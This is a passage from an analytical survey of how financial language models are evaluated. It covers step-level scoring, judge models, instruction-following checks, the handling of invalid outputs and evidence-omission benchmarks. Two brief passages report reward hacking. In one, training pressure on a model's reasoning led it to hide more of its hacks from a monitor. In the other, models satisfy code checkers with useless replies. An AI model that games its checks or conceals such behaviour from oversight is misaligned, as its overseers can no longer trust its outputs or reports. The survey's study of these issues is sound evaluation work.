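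A method called dynamic time warping then finds the cheapest way to pair up the two lists of steps in order. One step can pair with several steps in the other list, which allows for solutions that split or merge steps. The final score is:

alignment = 1 − (total cost of the pairs / number of pairs)

ChainEval = 0.9 × alignment + 0.1 × final answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong)

In the earnings-per-share example, the reference values are 100 and 2.00, and the model's are 120 and 2.00. If each pair's penalty is one minus its score and the wording matches perfectly, the first pair's penalty is 1, because 120 is 20% too high, and the second pair's is 0. The alignment is 0.5, so the ChainEval score is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55.

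ChainEval detects an error but gives full credit for the second step, in which the model divided by the wrong number of shares, because it compares only the result of each step. Another model that correctly calculated the 100 but then wrote 100/50 = 2.50 would score 0.45, so a single arithmetic error loses more points than two conceptual errors that cancel out. The final answer has a nominal weight of 0.1, but it is also the result of the last step, so it determines 55% of the score in a two-step problem.

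Xie and colleagues take the 5% tolerance from auditing, where smaller differences usually count as immaterial. Some tolerance is necessary because the reference solutions contain rounding. One advanced template rounds a monthly interest rate to four decimal places, which can change the interest by about 2%. But a tolerance can hide an omission. If the preferred dividends were only $5 million, the correct income would be $115 million, and the model's answer of $120 million would pass even though it doesn't subtract them.

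### Agreement with experts

Xie and colleagues had financial experts rate 100 responses from five models answering the same 20 questions. The experts rated the reasoning and the final answer separately, each from 1 to 5. ChainEval's Spearman correlation with the reasoning ratings was 0.655, compared with 0.469 for ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs that a response shares with the reference. A Spearman correlation is 1 if two scores rank the responses identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

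ChainEval is clearly better than counting shared words, but the 0.655 figure probably overstates how well it performs. Xie and colleagues chose the 0.1 weight to maximise agreement with expert ratings, and those ratings apparently came from the same exercise that produced the figure.

A bigger problem is that the experts' ratings of reasoning and of answers had a correlation above 0.94. Responses with good reasoning nearly always had good answers, so the sample can have contained very few cases like the earnings-per-share example, too few to show whether ChainEval recognises them. Checking only the final answer might have matched the experts' ratings just as well, but Xie and colleagues do not report that comparison.

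### Frontier, financial and mathematical models

Xie and colleagues tested 26 models, all from 2025 or earlier. They also read six models' solutions to the same 200 questions and recorded the main error, if any, in each, and experts reviewed the labels. The table shows some of the results, and the last column gives the share of solutions without an error.

| Model | Type | ChainEval | Right answers (%) | Without errors (%) |
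|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Frontier | 67.2 | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5 | Frontier | 66.6 | 82.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Frontier | 65.2 | 84.2 | 70.5 |
| Fin-R1 | Finance | 58.1 | 52.8 | 39.0 |
| DianJin-R1 | Finance | 52.0 | 37.7 | – |
| Fin-o1 | Finance | 41.5 | 52.8 | – |
| Finance-Qwen | Finance | 34.6 | 31.6 | 10.0 |
| Mathstral | Mathematics | 59.9 | 54.0 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Mathematics | 55.4 | 62.6 | – |
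| MetaMath | Mathematics | 7.9 | 24.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General | 60.4 | 65.4 | 34.0 |

Most of the frontier models, the strongest commercial systems of the time, had ChainEval scores between 65 and 67. A correct step loses points if its wording differs from the reference, so even a perfect solution rarely scores 100, and these scores do not mean that a third of the steps were wrong. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 80.5% of the solutions that people read.

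A comparison with the base model casts doubt on Xie and colleagues' conclusion that financial and mathematical training can substantially narrow the gap to frontier models. Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which beat them on ChainEval and on final answers. The Qwen model also beat all four mathematical models on both measures. Fin-o1 got more answers right than Llama 3.1 8B (52.8% against 32.7%) but had a lower ChainEval score (41.5 against 54.0).

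The 4,096-token limit on responses may have put reasoning models at a disadvantage. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the answers right, which is surprisingly low for a model that did well on other financial calculations. Some of its solutions probably hit the limit before reaching an answer, and the same may be true of DianJin-R1 and Fin-o1.

Fin-R1 did better in the manual check. It made no errors in 78 of the 200 solutions, compared with 68 for its base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 47 for Mathstral. The lead over Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could easily be chance. The lead over Mathstral is too large for that, even though Mathstral has the higher ChainEval score. Anyone who uses ChainEval to choose between small models should also read some of their solutions.

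Right answers with faulty working also seem common in small models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 65.4% of the answers right on the full test, but only 34.0% of its solutions in the manual check had no errors. For GPT-5-mini, the two figures are almost the same. Part of Qwen's gap may come from small errors that keep the answer within the 5% tolerance, or from strict grading.

### RusFinChain and partial credit

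*RusFinChain* (Arabov, 2026) adapts the method to Russian, with 5,280 questions on 172 topics. Its main score is an F1 for steps, which combines precision (the share of the model's steps that match a reference step) and recall (the share of reference steps that the model matched). A step's result can be up to 15% off, while the final answer has to be within 5%. Arabov justifies the looser limit for steps by saying that errors can accumulate over a calculation. This is odd, because accumulated errors should affect the final answer most.

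In the earnings-per-share example, the model's 120 is 20% too high and fails, while its 2.00 matches. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so the step F1 is 0.50. If the preferred dividends were $15 million, the correct values would be 105 and 2.10, and the model's 120 and 2.00 would be off by 14.3% and 4.8%. Both would pass, so the model would get a step F1 of 1.00 and credit for the right answer, despite making both mistakes.

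Arabov also proposes softer scores. One replaces the 15% cut-off with a curve that gives less credit as the error grows:

credit = exp(−δ² / (2 × 0.15²))

Here δ is the difference between the two values divided by the larger one. For 120 and 100, δ is 0.167 and the credit is 0.54, so the F1 for the faulty solution rises from 0.50 to 0.77. Another version compares each step with all the steps in the other list and gives most weight to the closest match. This helps when a model works in a different order, but it makes almost no difference in this example. Partial credit makes sense for rounding errors, but the formula can't distinguish a rounding error from a forgotten deduction.

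Arabov tested eight open models with up to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 of the questions. Their average step F1 was 0.65, but only 29% of their final answers were right. Arabov concludes that the models can lay out the reasoning but often fail at the final calculation.

Much of this gap has a simpler explanation. The questions take about three steps on average. If a model has a 65% chance of getting each step right and needs all three, it will get 0.65³ = 27% of the answers right. This calculation is rough because F1 is not the probability of a correct step. For the basic questions, which take two steps, the calculation predicts 52%, but the models got 37% right, so they may have had extra difficulty there.

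The softer scores correlate more strongly than the original F1 with whether the final answer is correct (up to 0.48, compared with 0.39). Arabov counts this as an advantage, but step scores are most useful when they differ from the answer's score, as they should for the earnings-per-share solution. Agreement with expert ratings would be a better test, and Arabov had only begun a small study to measure it.

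### GPT-4o as a judge

Templates work only for questions that someone has turned into a program. For other questions, an evaluator can ask a second language model to read the solution and find the first mistake. Ke and colleagues used GPT-4o this way to produce training data for Llama-Fin's preference alignment. The jointly trained checkpoint wrote solutions to questions from the CFA preparation material, and GPT-4o then helped make two kinds of preference data.

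Final-answer preference data consist of whole solutions. GPT-4o compares the model's final choice with the reference answer, and training then favours solutions with correct choices over those with incorrect ones. Ke and colleagues describe this as judging the entire solution, but they prompt GPT-4o to compare only the final answers and do no extra reasoning.

Stepwise preference data compare two versions of a single step in a solution. GPT-4o receives a solution with a wrong answer, quotes the first incorrect step and writes a correction. The training prompt then contains the question, the correct steps before the mistake and the words "What is the next step?" The model is trained to prefer the corrected step to the original. Training on preferences between whole solutions also makes the model less likely to produce the correct steps in a wrong solution. Stepwise data avoid this because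 they target only the mistake.

Suppose the model doesn't subtract the preferred dividends but uses the right number of shares, so it answers 120/50 = 2.40. GPT-4o can then replace "income for ordinary shareholders is 120" with "120 − 20 = 100", and the model learns from the correction. If the model also uses the wrong number of shares, 60, the two mistakes cancel out and it answers 120/60 = 2.00. GPT-4o marks this answer as correct, so the solution skips the stepwise check. It becomes a preferred example, and training rewards both mistakes.

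Lucky answers are common on multiple-choice exams. The jointly trained checkpoint scored 62.3% on the easier CFA test. If it solved some of the questions and picked at random from three options on the rest, it solved about 43% and got another 19% right by chance. About 30% of its right answers would then be lucky. If the training questions were similarly difficult, many of the preferred solutions could contain faulty reasoning.

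Preference alignment raised the score on the hard CFA questions by 20 points, but Ke and colleagues did not test the two kinds of data separately, so it is unclear how much the step corrections contributed. In a less successful earlier version, they simply trained the model to prefer existing or GPT-4o-written responses to its own. That version also used different questions, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the step corrections.

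### Correct solutions with low scores

A template contains only one solution, even when the problem has several valid ones. Another way to calculate earnings per share is to divide the income and the preferred dividends separately by the number of shares, then subtract the second result from the first. The table compares this solution with others, using the same assumptions as before.

| Solution | Correct reasoning? | ChainEval | Step F1 |
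|---|---|---|---|
| 120 − 20 = 100; 100/50 = 2.00 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 120/50 = 2.40; 20/50 = 0.40; 2.40 − 0.40 = 2.00 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Income is 120; 120/60 = 2.00 | No | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 120/60 = 2.00 | No | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The correct alternative gets the lowest score on both measures because two of its three steps have no counterpart in the reference. The faulty solution gets a higher F1 if the model omits its first step, because that leaves one fewer wrong step to count. A low score may therefore mean only that the model took another route or wrote more steps.

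Manual grading did not entirely avoid this problem. One error that Xie and colleagues recorded for GPT-5-mini was calculating a change as the new value minus the old one. This is the usual convention, but the reference solution subtracted the new value from the old one.

### Mistakes by the graders

A judge model could accept the alternative solution, but it also makes mistakes. GPT-4o scored only 74.4% on the hard CFA questions. Some of the exercises that Ke and colleagues extracted from books had no answer, so they used GPT-4o's answers, and the judge may then have compared solutions with its own errors. Their prompt also requires the first wrong step to be an intermediate one, so if a model reasons correctly and then picks the wrong option, GPT-4o has to mark a correct step as wrong. Ke and colleagues do not report how often experts agreed with its corrections.

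People also misgrade steps. Xie and colleagues cite "3,592,610.3 × 1.8632 = $6,693,751.51" as an arithmetic error by GPT-5-mini and put the correct total at about $6.68 million, but the multiplication is right. Rounding 1.8632 to 1.86 gives the lower figure, and the 0.2% difference is well within the 5% tolerance.

Arabov's paper has similar problems. Two of its five examples of wrong final answers are within 5% of the reference. One is a tax bill of 25,705 roubles, where the correct amount is 25,805.26. If the scoring program also marked other answers this close as wrong, the models' true accuracy was higher than 29%.

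Programs can also misread a response. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to extract final answers and told it to copy the last number in the solution. If a solution ends with "earnings per share were $2.00 in 2025", GPT-4.1 would extract 2025 if it followed the instruction literally. Extraction may also vary between runs. GPT-5 got 82.0% of the answers right on the full test but 69.5% on a random sample of 200 questions, and Xie and colleagues do not explain the difference, which is too large to be chance.

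### What the templates leave out

Changing the numbers in a question prevents a model from memorising the answer, but it can still memorise the method. The ten versions of a FinChain template differ only in their names and numbers, so the 2,900 questions contain 290 different problems. The templates are also public, so a developer could generate thousands of practice questions from them.

FinChain's published compound-interest templates give the model only the figures it needs. A company report might list both the year-end and the average number of shares, and the model would have to choose the right one. If the question gives only one number of shares, the model can't make the second mistake in the earnings-per-share example.

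Random numbers can also produce unrealistic problems. In one of Arabov's examples, a call option (the right to buy a share at a fixed price) costs 33.33 roubles, but using it immediately would bring in 41.68 roubles. Traders would normally buy such an option at once and push up its price, so an analyst would suspect an error in the data. The reference solution simply sets the option's remaining value to zero.

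### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Even a perfect grader can check only what the model wrote. The model might have recalled the answer or guessed it from the options, then written steps that lead to it. This is less likely with a long calculation, where a small model usually needs the intermediate results, than with a question it can answer from memory.

Training on the steps may make them less reliable as evidence. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, terms related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of solving the task) became 61% less frequent, but the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Ke and colleagues trained Llama-Fin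 to favour correct steps, so it may not have this problem, but their tests could not have detected it.

An evaluator can check whether a model uses its written steps by changing one of them. In the earnings-per-share example, the evaluator would replace the correct intermediate result of 100 with 90 and let the model continue. If the model answers 1.80, it used the altered number. If it still answers 2.00, it either noticed the change or got its answer some other way, and the evaluator would have to read the response to tell which. FinChain and RusFinChain already store the value of every step, so this test would be easy to add.

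## Testing whether a model follows financial instructions

A model can get every step of an earnings-per-share calculation right and still return an answer the user can't use. For example, a bank might ask for the figure in dollars, in a table of at most four rows, and the model might write three paragraphs with the answer in cents.

Financial instructions often specify an answer's format, units, length and order. They can also require a disclosure, or apply only in certain circumstances. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, gives the example of a disclosure to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The disclosure has to report material developments, but it can't include forward-looking statements without safe-harbour language (a standard warning that forecasts may prove wrong). To follow this rule, a model has to recognise which of its sentences are forecasts.

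Some instructions apply to only part of a response, such as a 50-word limit on the risks section. According to *IFHierBench* (2026), existing benchmarks miss these instructions because they apply every check to the whole response. MT-Bench, on which Llama-Fin lost half a point, is even less specific, because its judge gives each response a single score that doesn't show which instruction the model broke.

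### Checks by code and by a judge model

A short program can count words, look for a required phrase or test whether a table has four rows, but it can't easily assess whether a response's tone suits a cautious client. *MaXIFE* (2025) therefore uses code to check conditions such as format, keywords and length, and a judge model to check style and tone.

Checking responses with code takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but the code checks only what the programmer thought of. In an example from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a request with a full explanation, which three judge models rated 9.33 out of 10. When the same request also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checking program gave this reply full credit, but the judges rated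 it 2.00.

The problem gets worse when developers train on such checks. Yoon and colleagues rewarded five small models for passing them, which raised the average score for meeting constraints from 27% to 45% but lowered answer quality from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. When they added a bonus for responses that would also be likely answers to the request without its constraints, quality was 4.6, but the constraint score rose only to 35%.

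A judge model can assess whether a risk warning is adequate, but it may be biased. *FireBench* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of business tasks, used code to check format and order, and GPT-4.1 to judge required and forbidden content. GPT-4.1 was also one of the 11 models tested, and it came first or joint first in both categories that it judged, with 94.5% in each. It also came first in two categories checked by code, so those scores may be accurate, but a judge from another company would have made them easier to trust.

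### What FIFE checks

*Financial Instruction Following Evaluation (FIFE)* (Matlin, Siddharth and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check whether models follow financial instructions. It tested 53 models on 88 human-written prompts, without giving the models any solved examples. Matlin also led the FLaME suite.

The code repository for gtfintechlab's *FIFE* has more than 40 finance-specific checkers, small programs that each read a response and return a pass or a fail. A prompt can chain several checkers, and *FIFE* records each result and whether the response passed them all. The individual results let developers give partial credit when they use the checks as rewards in training.

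The repository names ten core checkers. One is "var_numbered_boldusd", which presumably requires a numbered list of value-at-risk figures (estimates of how much a portfolio could lose) with the dollar amounts in bold. Another, "six_bullets_verb_buyback", seems to require six bullet points with certain verbs and a mention of share buybacks. All ten names refer to layout or structure, and none to a correct result. If the checkers do only what their names suggest, a response could report a value at risk of $2 million when the correct figure is $20 million and still pass.

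FIFE takes its core scoring code from IFEval, the general test on which the Capital One model lost almost half of its score. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also tries altered versions, such as one without Markdown symbols or without the first or last line, and a check passes if any version meets it. This keeps a harmless opening like "Here is your table" from causing a failure, but it could also miss a closing line that breaks a rule, such as a forbidden recommendation to buy the shares.

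The table shows the best model of each kind. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, while an open-source model usually comes with its training data and code as well.

| Best model | Strict (%) | Loose (%) | Prompts passed, strict | Prompts passed, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 76.1 | 79.5 | 67 | 70 |
| Proprietary | 65.9 | 70.5 | 58 | 62 |
| Open-source | 45.5 | 48.9 | 40 | 43 |

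The last two columns are inferred from the percentages. All six percentages match a whole number of prompts out of 88, so they are almost certainly the share of prompts in which a model met every constraint. The share of individual constraints met would usually be higher. The two measures are easy to confuse, and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages the strict and loose versions of both into one IFEval score.

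Loose scoring rescued only three or four prompts per model, so most failures involved more than a stray line or symbol.

The open-weight model leads the proprietary one by nine of the 88 prompts, or 10 points. This lead is uncertain because chance could explain it if the two models got different results on 23 or more prompts. The open-weight model's 31-point lead over the best open-source model is too large for chance to explain.

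The abstract groups the models by how open they are and gives no result for finance-tuned models, so these figures don't show whether financial training helps or harms instruction following. The models are also more than a year old. Example runs in the repository date from August 2025, and the leading companies have since released several new models.

### A trading prompt with its checks

Artificial Analysis' *Trading Multi-Step Retention (TMR-1)* is a single prompt that combines instructions with arithmetic. The model has to review a client's three closed trades and meet these conditions:

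- It must avoid certain banned words throughout.
- Its title depends on the profit or loss, so it has to calculate this before writing the first line.
- A later part must use a conclusion that the model reached earlier.
- The response must end with an exact template.

One of the trades is a short sale, in which the investor sells borrowed shares and profits if the price falls before they buy them back. Suppose the client made $500 on the first trade and lost $300 on the second, then sold 100 shares short at $40 and bought them back at $44. The short sale lost $400, so the client lost $200 overall. A model that counted the $400 loss as a gain would report a profit of $600.

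One arithmetic error can make a model fail several checks even if it understood and followed every instruction. If the title has to state whether the client made money, the wrong total will make the title wrong, along with any later conclusion or template that uses that total. An evaluator could separate calculation from instruction following by running the prompt again with the correct total supplied. If the model then passes, the calculation was the problem.

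### Six constraints at 95% each

A model that usually meets each constraint can still fail often when a prompt has many of them. If it meets each of six constraints 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, the chance that it meets all six is:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

About one response in four would break at least one rule. To meet all six rules in 95% of responses, the model would have to meet each one about 99.1% of the time.

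However, failures may not be independent. If no two occurred in the same response, the six 5% failure rates would add up to 30%, and 70% of responses would meet all six constraints. If failures always occurred together, 95% of responses would meet them all. The 74% is therefore close to the worst case for these success rates.

In practice, failures tend to cluster in the same tasks. *ComplexIF* (2026) compared the results of 14 models with the results predicted if constraints failed independently. Every model did better than predicted, by about 3 points on tasks with two constraints and 6 points on tasks with three. The paper attributes this to some tasks in which every constraint is hard to meet. Errors like the one in the trading example also cause clustering, because one wrong number can break several rules.

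*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found a much larger difference. With eight constraints, 15 models met each one 40.7% of the time on average, and met all eight 5.7% of the time. If meeting one constraint were independent of meeting the others, the rate for all eight would be only 0.08%. Some of this difference comes from averaging strong and weak models. If half of the models met every constraint and the other half met none, the average would be 50% both for each constraint and for all eight together.

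Adding constraints can also make each one harder to meet. In the same experiments, the success rate for a single constraint fell from about 72% when it was the only one to 41% when there were eight. One reason, as *Instruction Capacity* (2026) points out, is that all the requirements apply to the same text, so each one narrows the choices left for the others. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gives the example of limits on words, sentences and words per sentence, where any two are easier to follow than all three. In finance, an 80-word disclosure in a 100-word note leaves 20 words for the analysis. A bank that tests each rule separately may therefore overestimate how well a model will follow them together.

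Small changes to a prompt can also affect how reliably a model follows instructions. The best model in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) scored 92.1% on IFEval but 71.0% on a stricter measure of reliability across ten variants of each prompt.

### Newer models and general tests

FireBench's tasks resemble office work in a bank, though it isn't a financial benchmark. In one task, the model has to sort a table, such as a financial summary, and return the top rows word for word. Zhang and colleagues tested three models with and without reasoning. The table below shows the percentage of correct responses for each model, first without reasoning and then with it.

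| Model | Format | Ordered questions | Table ranking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 63.3 → 62.2 | 52.5 → 53.5 | 16.0 → 93.0 | 58.6 → 72.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 56.6 → 54.6 | 63.0 → 61.0 | 8.5 → 72.5 | 62.1 → 63.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65.6 → 39.9 | 69.8 → 72.0 | 38.0 → 76.0 | 66.3 → 66.6 |

Reasoning helped a lot with ranking, which requires many comparisons, but all three models did worse on format, with drops ranging from slight to large. A buyer who chose a reasoning model for its calculations could therefore get more responses that the buyer's software can't read. DeepSeek V3.1 had the best overall score of the 11 models, at 74.0%.

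Models score higher on IFBench, the benchmark Yoon and colleagues used. Grok 4.3 ranks first with 83.3% on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* reports that the benchmark's 58 constraints were new when it appeared, because models had overfitted to those in older tests. But IFBench also uses code to score responses, and Yoon and colleagues found that frontier models with higher scores on it tended to give poorer answers.

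Researchers who train models for finance don't always test whether the models follow instructions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) mention in *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* that a financial assistant must follow unfamiliar instructions, but the three general tests they used to measure forgetting cover knowledge, common sense and school science. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) shows that testing instruction following is practical, since it reports strict and loose IFEval scores for small models meant for economic research.

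### Format failures in other scores

Poor instruction following can also lower a score meant to measure something else. In *FinCall-Surprise* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models read the transcript of a company's earnings call and predicted whether its next earnings would be well above or well below analysts' forecasts. They had to write "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE" inside double square brackets. Two of the four models that the paper classes as finance-tuned, Fin-LLaMa3 and LLaMa-RAG, had accuracies of 12% and 10%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

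Shu and colleagues found that these two models often ignored the format and sometimes wrote meaningless sentences. They suspect the cause was too much training on narrow financial data. Both models also tended to answer "negative", although about 85% of the correct answers were positive. A model that always answered "negative" in the right format would have scored only about 15%, so without a count of the invalid outputs, we can't tell how much format errors contributed to the low scores.

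The evidence about financial training is even weaker. The paper cited for LLaMa-RAG is about general training with retrieved documents, so LLaMa-RAG may not be a financial model. Fin-LLaMa, which was tuned for finance, scored 74%, similar to the general models.

The Japanese study by Okochi and colleagues shows how a few such failures can affect a close comparison. They instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 1.44 million examples. Roughly 44% of these came from a mainly financial set, and most of the rest were maths problems. The trained model averaged 70.7% on five financial tests, while Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version averaged 71.0%. The prompt required the final answer in a marked box, and repetition and format errors caused most of the shortfall.

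The gap was only 0.35 points. If the official version had no invalid outputs, a 0.5% invalid rate in the newly trained model would be enough to explain it. A judge model scored the newly trained model higher on financial conversations, at 8.4 out of 10 compared with 8.1, so weaker financial knowledge doesn't seem to be the cause. Its format errors became rarer as training continued, which suggests that it needed more instruction tuning. Shu and colleagues, by contrast, suspect that their model had too much of the wrong kind.

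### How to count invalid outputs

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. Model A gives 80 valid answers, 60 of them right, and 20 invalid ones. Model B gives 100 valid answers, 66 of them right.

| | Invalid counted as wrong | Invalid excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 75% |
| Model B | 66% | 66% |

Which model scores higher depends on how the evaluator treats invalid outputs. The evaluator can also repair these outputs, by hand or with a more flexible program. If 12 of Model A's 20 invalid outputs contain a clear answer and 8 of those are right, its score becomes 68%.

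Shu and colleagues marked an output wrong if they couldn't read it, because they consider following instructions an essential part of the task. This makes sense for a bank whose software can only process a label. But a trivial fault can hide a correct answer. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a strict program rejected 211 of 612 responses from a judge model because they had Markdown code fences around them. One extra line of code could have removed the fences, but the researchers kept to the format they had set in advance.

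Excluding invalid outputs brings a score closer to a measure of knowledge only when failures are random, which they often aren't. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a simple answer-extraction program failed on 0.1% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's responses to one set of school science questions and 25.2% of its responses to a graduate-level set. If harder questions also cause more failures within a single test, excluding the failed responses makes the model look better than it is. Models may also end up being compared on different questions. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) excludes malformed responses, which leaves 626 trials for GPT 5.1 and 554 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

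Even two scores in the same paper may treat failed outputs differently. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a test of computer-checked mathematics, excludes them from F1 but includes them in the denominator for accuracy.

Evaluators should report the score with invalid outputs excluded and with them counted as failures, along with the number of invalid outputs and their causes. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports both scores and uses the one that excludes invalid outputs as its main score. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) keeps every output in the denominator and records separately whether the format was valid and whether the program could read an answer.

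A bank can use these figures to choose the score that fits its use. If its software rejects anything in the wrong format, Model A's 60% is the right score. If an analyst reads every response, 68% is closer to the performance the bank would see. The 75% would apply only if the bank could rerun the 20 failed questions until it got valid answers, and the model did as well on them as on the other 80.

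## Finding all the evidence and noticing missing information

A response can be in the right format and still be incomplete. Suppose an analyst asks for a company's revenue figures and the model returns this year's but not last year's. The figure is correct and the response passes the format check, but the analyst can't work out how fast revenue grew. Li and Liu found the opposite problem after fine-tuning, when models added amounts that weren't in the source.

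### MultiFinGround's paired tasks

In *Recognition Is Not Grounding*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that understand an accounting concept also find every figure for it. Their benchmark, MultiFinGround, was released in October 2026 and uses the 2025 annual reports of 90 companies, 30 each in English, French and Greek. European rules require these companies to tag the figures in their main financial statements with concepts from a shared list, so the same tag marks "revenue" in English and "chiffre d'affaires" in French. The tags served as the answer key, and the models saw the reports without them.

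Two of the four tasks use the same 521 groups of excerpts, each with one excerpt per language. In concept recognition, the figures for one concept are marked, and the model picks that concept from four options. In evidence selection, the model gets the concept's name and has to find every figure that expresses it. On average, about 8 of the 41 numbered figures in a group are correct.

The paper illustrates this with invented reports, each giving a company's revenue and profit. The English company has revenue of €420 million and the Greek one €130 million. The French company reports revenue of €280 million for this year and €250 million for last year. If a model selects only 420, 280 and 130, its answer lacks the 250 needed to calculate the French company's revenue growth, which is (280 − 250)/250 = 12%.

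The F1 score hardly reflects this. The model's precision is 1.00 and its recall is 0.75, so its F1 is 0.86. A model that selected all seven figures, including the three profits, would have both years' revenue but would score an F1 of only 0.73. Qian and colleagues therefore also count the groups in which a model missed at least one figure.

The other two tasks test related skills. In fact identification, the model finds the financial values in a passage and classifies them, for instance as an amount on a given date or over a period. In the odd-one-out task, it gets four excerpts and must pick the one whose marked figures express a different concept, without a list of possible concepts.

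### What the general models missed

Eight general models recognised 97.3% to 99.4% of the concepts, but they missed at least one figure in 26.6% to 41.9% of the groups they recognised.

The 41.9% at the top of that range overstates how often Qwen3.8-27B overlooked evidence. The model gave no valid answer in 34% of all groups, mostly because it ran out of tokens, and the scoring counts such a response as missing everything. These responses account for about four-fifths of its misses. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had the same problem in 23% of groups. The other six models almost always gave a valid answer but still missed something in 26.6% to 38.5% of the groups they recognised, which is a large gap between recognising a concept and finding the evidence for it.

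Omissions tend to cluster, as broken constraints do. When Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one figure in a group, it had usually missed several. It found roughly 80% of the figures in the groups it recognised. If its omissions were independent, it would find all eight figures in a typical group only about 17% of the time (0.8⁸), but it found every figure in 65% of groups.

The answer key counts every column, so a model could miss values by skipping the previous year's column or by taking only the total from a row that splits an amount by business segment. The published summary of the prompt mentions previous years but not segments, so some omissions may occur because the model is unfamiliar with the rule, as in entity recognition.

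The answer key also contains some errors. Two financial experts reviewed a tenth of the groups and corrected at least one figure in 15% of those. The corrections changed F1 scores by no more than 1.4 points. Omission rates could be more sensitive to such errors, because a single wrong figure in the key can cause a complete answer to be scored as incomplete.

The four commercial models in the test ran with reasoning switched off, and they weren't their companies' strongest models. Qwen3.5-122B, which had the fewest omissions, reasoned by default, so reasoning might reduce the commercial models' omissions too.

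The recognition scores also overstate what the models can do, because the four answer options help them. A simple program that picked the option sharing the most words with the English table rows got 70% right. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash recognised 98.3% of concepts from the options but scored only 35.6% on the odd-one-out task, where random guessing would get 25%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.1% on that task, so the task is reasonable.

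### Four specialised models and their base models

Qian and colleagues also tested four specialised models and the general models they came from. Plutus is a model for Greek finance, and its base, Llama-Krikri, is a general model adapted to Greek. This version of Fin-o1 started from Qwen3-8B, not Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell shows the base model's score, then the specialised model's. Scores are F1 for the first and third tasks and accuracy for the other two.

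| Specialised model | Base model | Fact identification | Concept recognition | Evidence selection | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5 → 31.1 | 88.3 → 82.7 | 57.0 → 66.8 | 30.5 → 27.5 |
| Fin-o1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 70.7 → 51.0 | 94.2 → 87.3 | 80.4 → 74.3 | 68.7 → 47.4 |
| ODA-Fin-RL-8B | Qwen3-8B | 70.7 → 69.8 | 94.2 → 90.6 | 80.4 → 81.1 | 68.7 → 45.7 |
| Plutus-8B-Instruct | Llama-Krikri-8B-Instruct | 37.3 → 12.6 | 84.1 → 77.5 | 44.9 → 10.7 | 27.3 → 27.2 |

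All four specialised models did worse than their base models on fact identification, concept recognition and the odd-one-out task. The decline is clearest for Fin-o1, which lost about 20 points on fact identification and 21 on the odd-one-out task even though it almost always gave a valid answer.

ODA-Fin lost 23 points on the odd-one-out task for a different reason. It used up its 16,384 tokens on 43% of the questions without giving a valid answer. About 81% of its valid answers were right, compared with 69% for its base model, though it probably finished the easier questions more often. Leaving out the 7% of outputs that were invalid also removes its loss on concept recognition, and its 0.9-point loss on fact identification is too small to mean much. ODA-Fin seems to have at least as much knowledge as its base model, but a bank using it would often wait a long time and get no valid answer.

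Plutus gave invalid outputs, many of them empty, 80% of the time on fact identification and 71% on evidence selection, so those two scores are weak evidence about its financial knowledge. All its outputs on concept recognition were valid, but it still scored nearly 7 points below its base model.

Some of the odd-one-out scores are too close to chance to compare. With 534 questions, random guessing would usually score between 21% and 29%. Fin-R1, Plutus and Llama-Krikri all fall in that range, and Plutus got one fewer question right than its base model.

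Fin-R1's gain of about 10 points on evidence selection is the best result for specialised training. It found exactly the right set of figures in 23.4% of groups, compared with 7.5% for its base model. It still missed something in 71.7% of the groups it recognised, compared with 88.7% for the base model. Unlike its base model, Fin-R1 reasons before it answers. Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size that also reasons, scored 80.4, so the gain may come more from reasoning than from financial training.

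### What RealFin counts as correct

Sometimes the documents don't contain the information a model needs. An accountant calculating the depreciation on a machine needs to know which method the company uses, and should ask if nobody has said.

*RealFin* (February 2026) tests 15 models on questions of this kind. Its 2,020 questions resemble those in English exams for investment professionals and Chinese exams for accountants. Of these, 1,178 are complete, and the researchers made the other 842 by removing a premise, such as the accounting standard or the valuation method. In a third version, they replaced the expected answer to the revised questions with "none of the above".

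The scores are easy to misread without knowing what the scoring accepts:

| Form of the question | Correct answer | Result if the model declines to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The exam answer | Wrong |
| Premise removed | The original exam answer | Wrong |
| None of the above | "None of the above" | Wrong |

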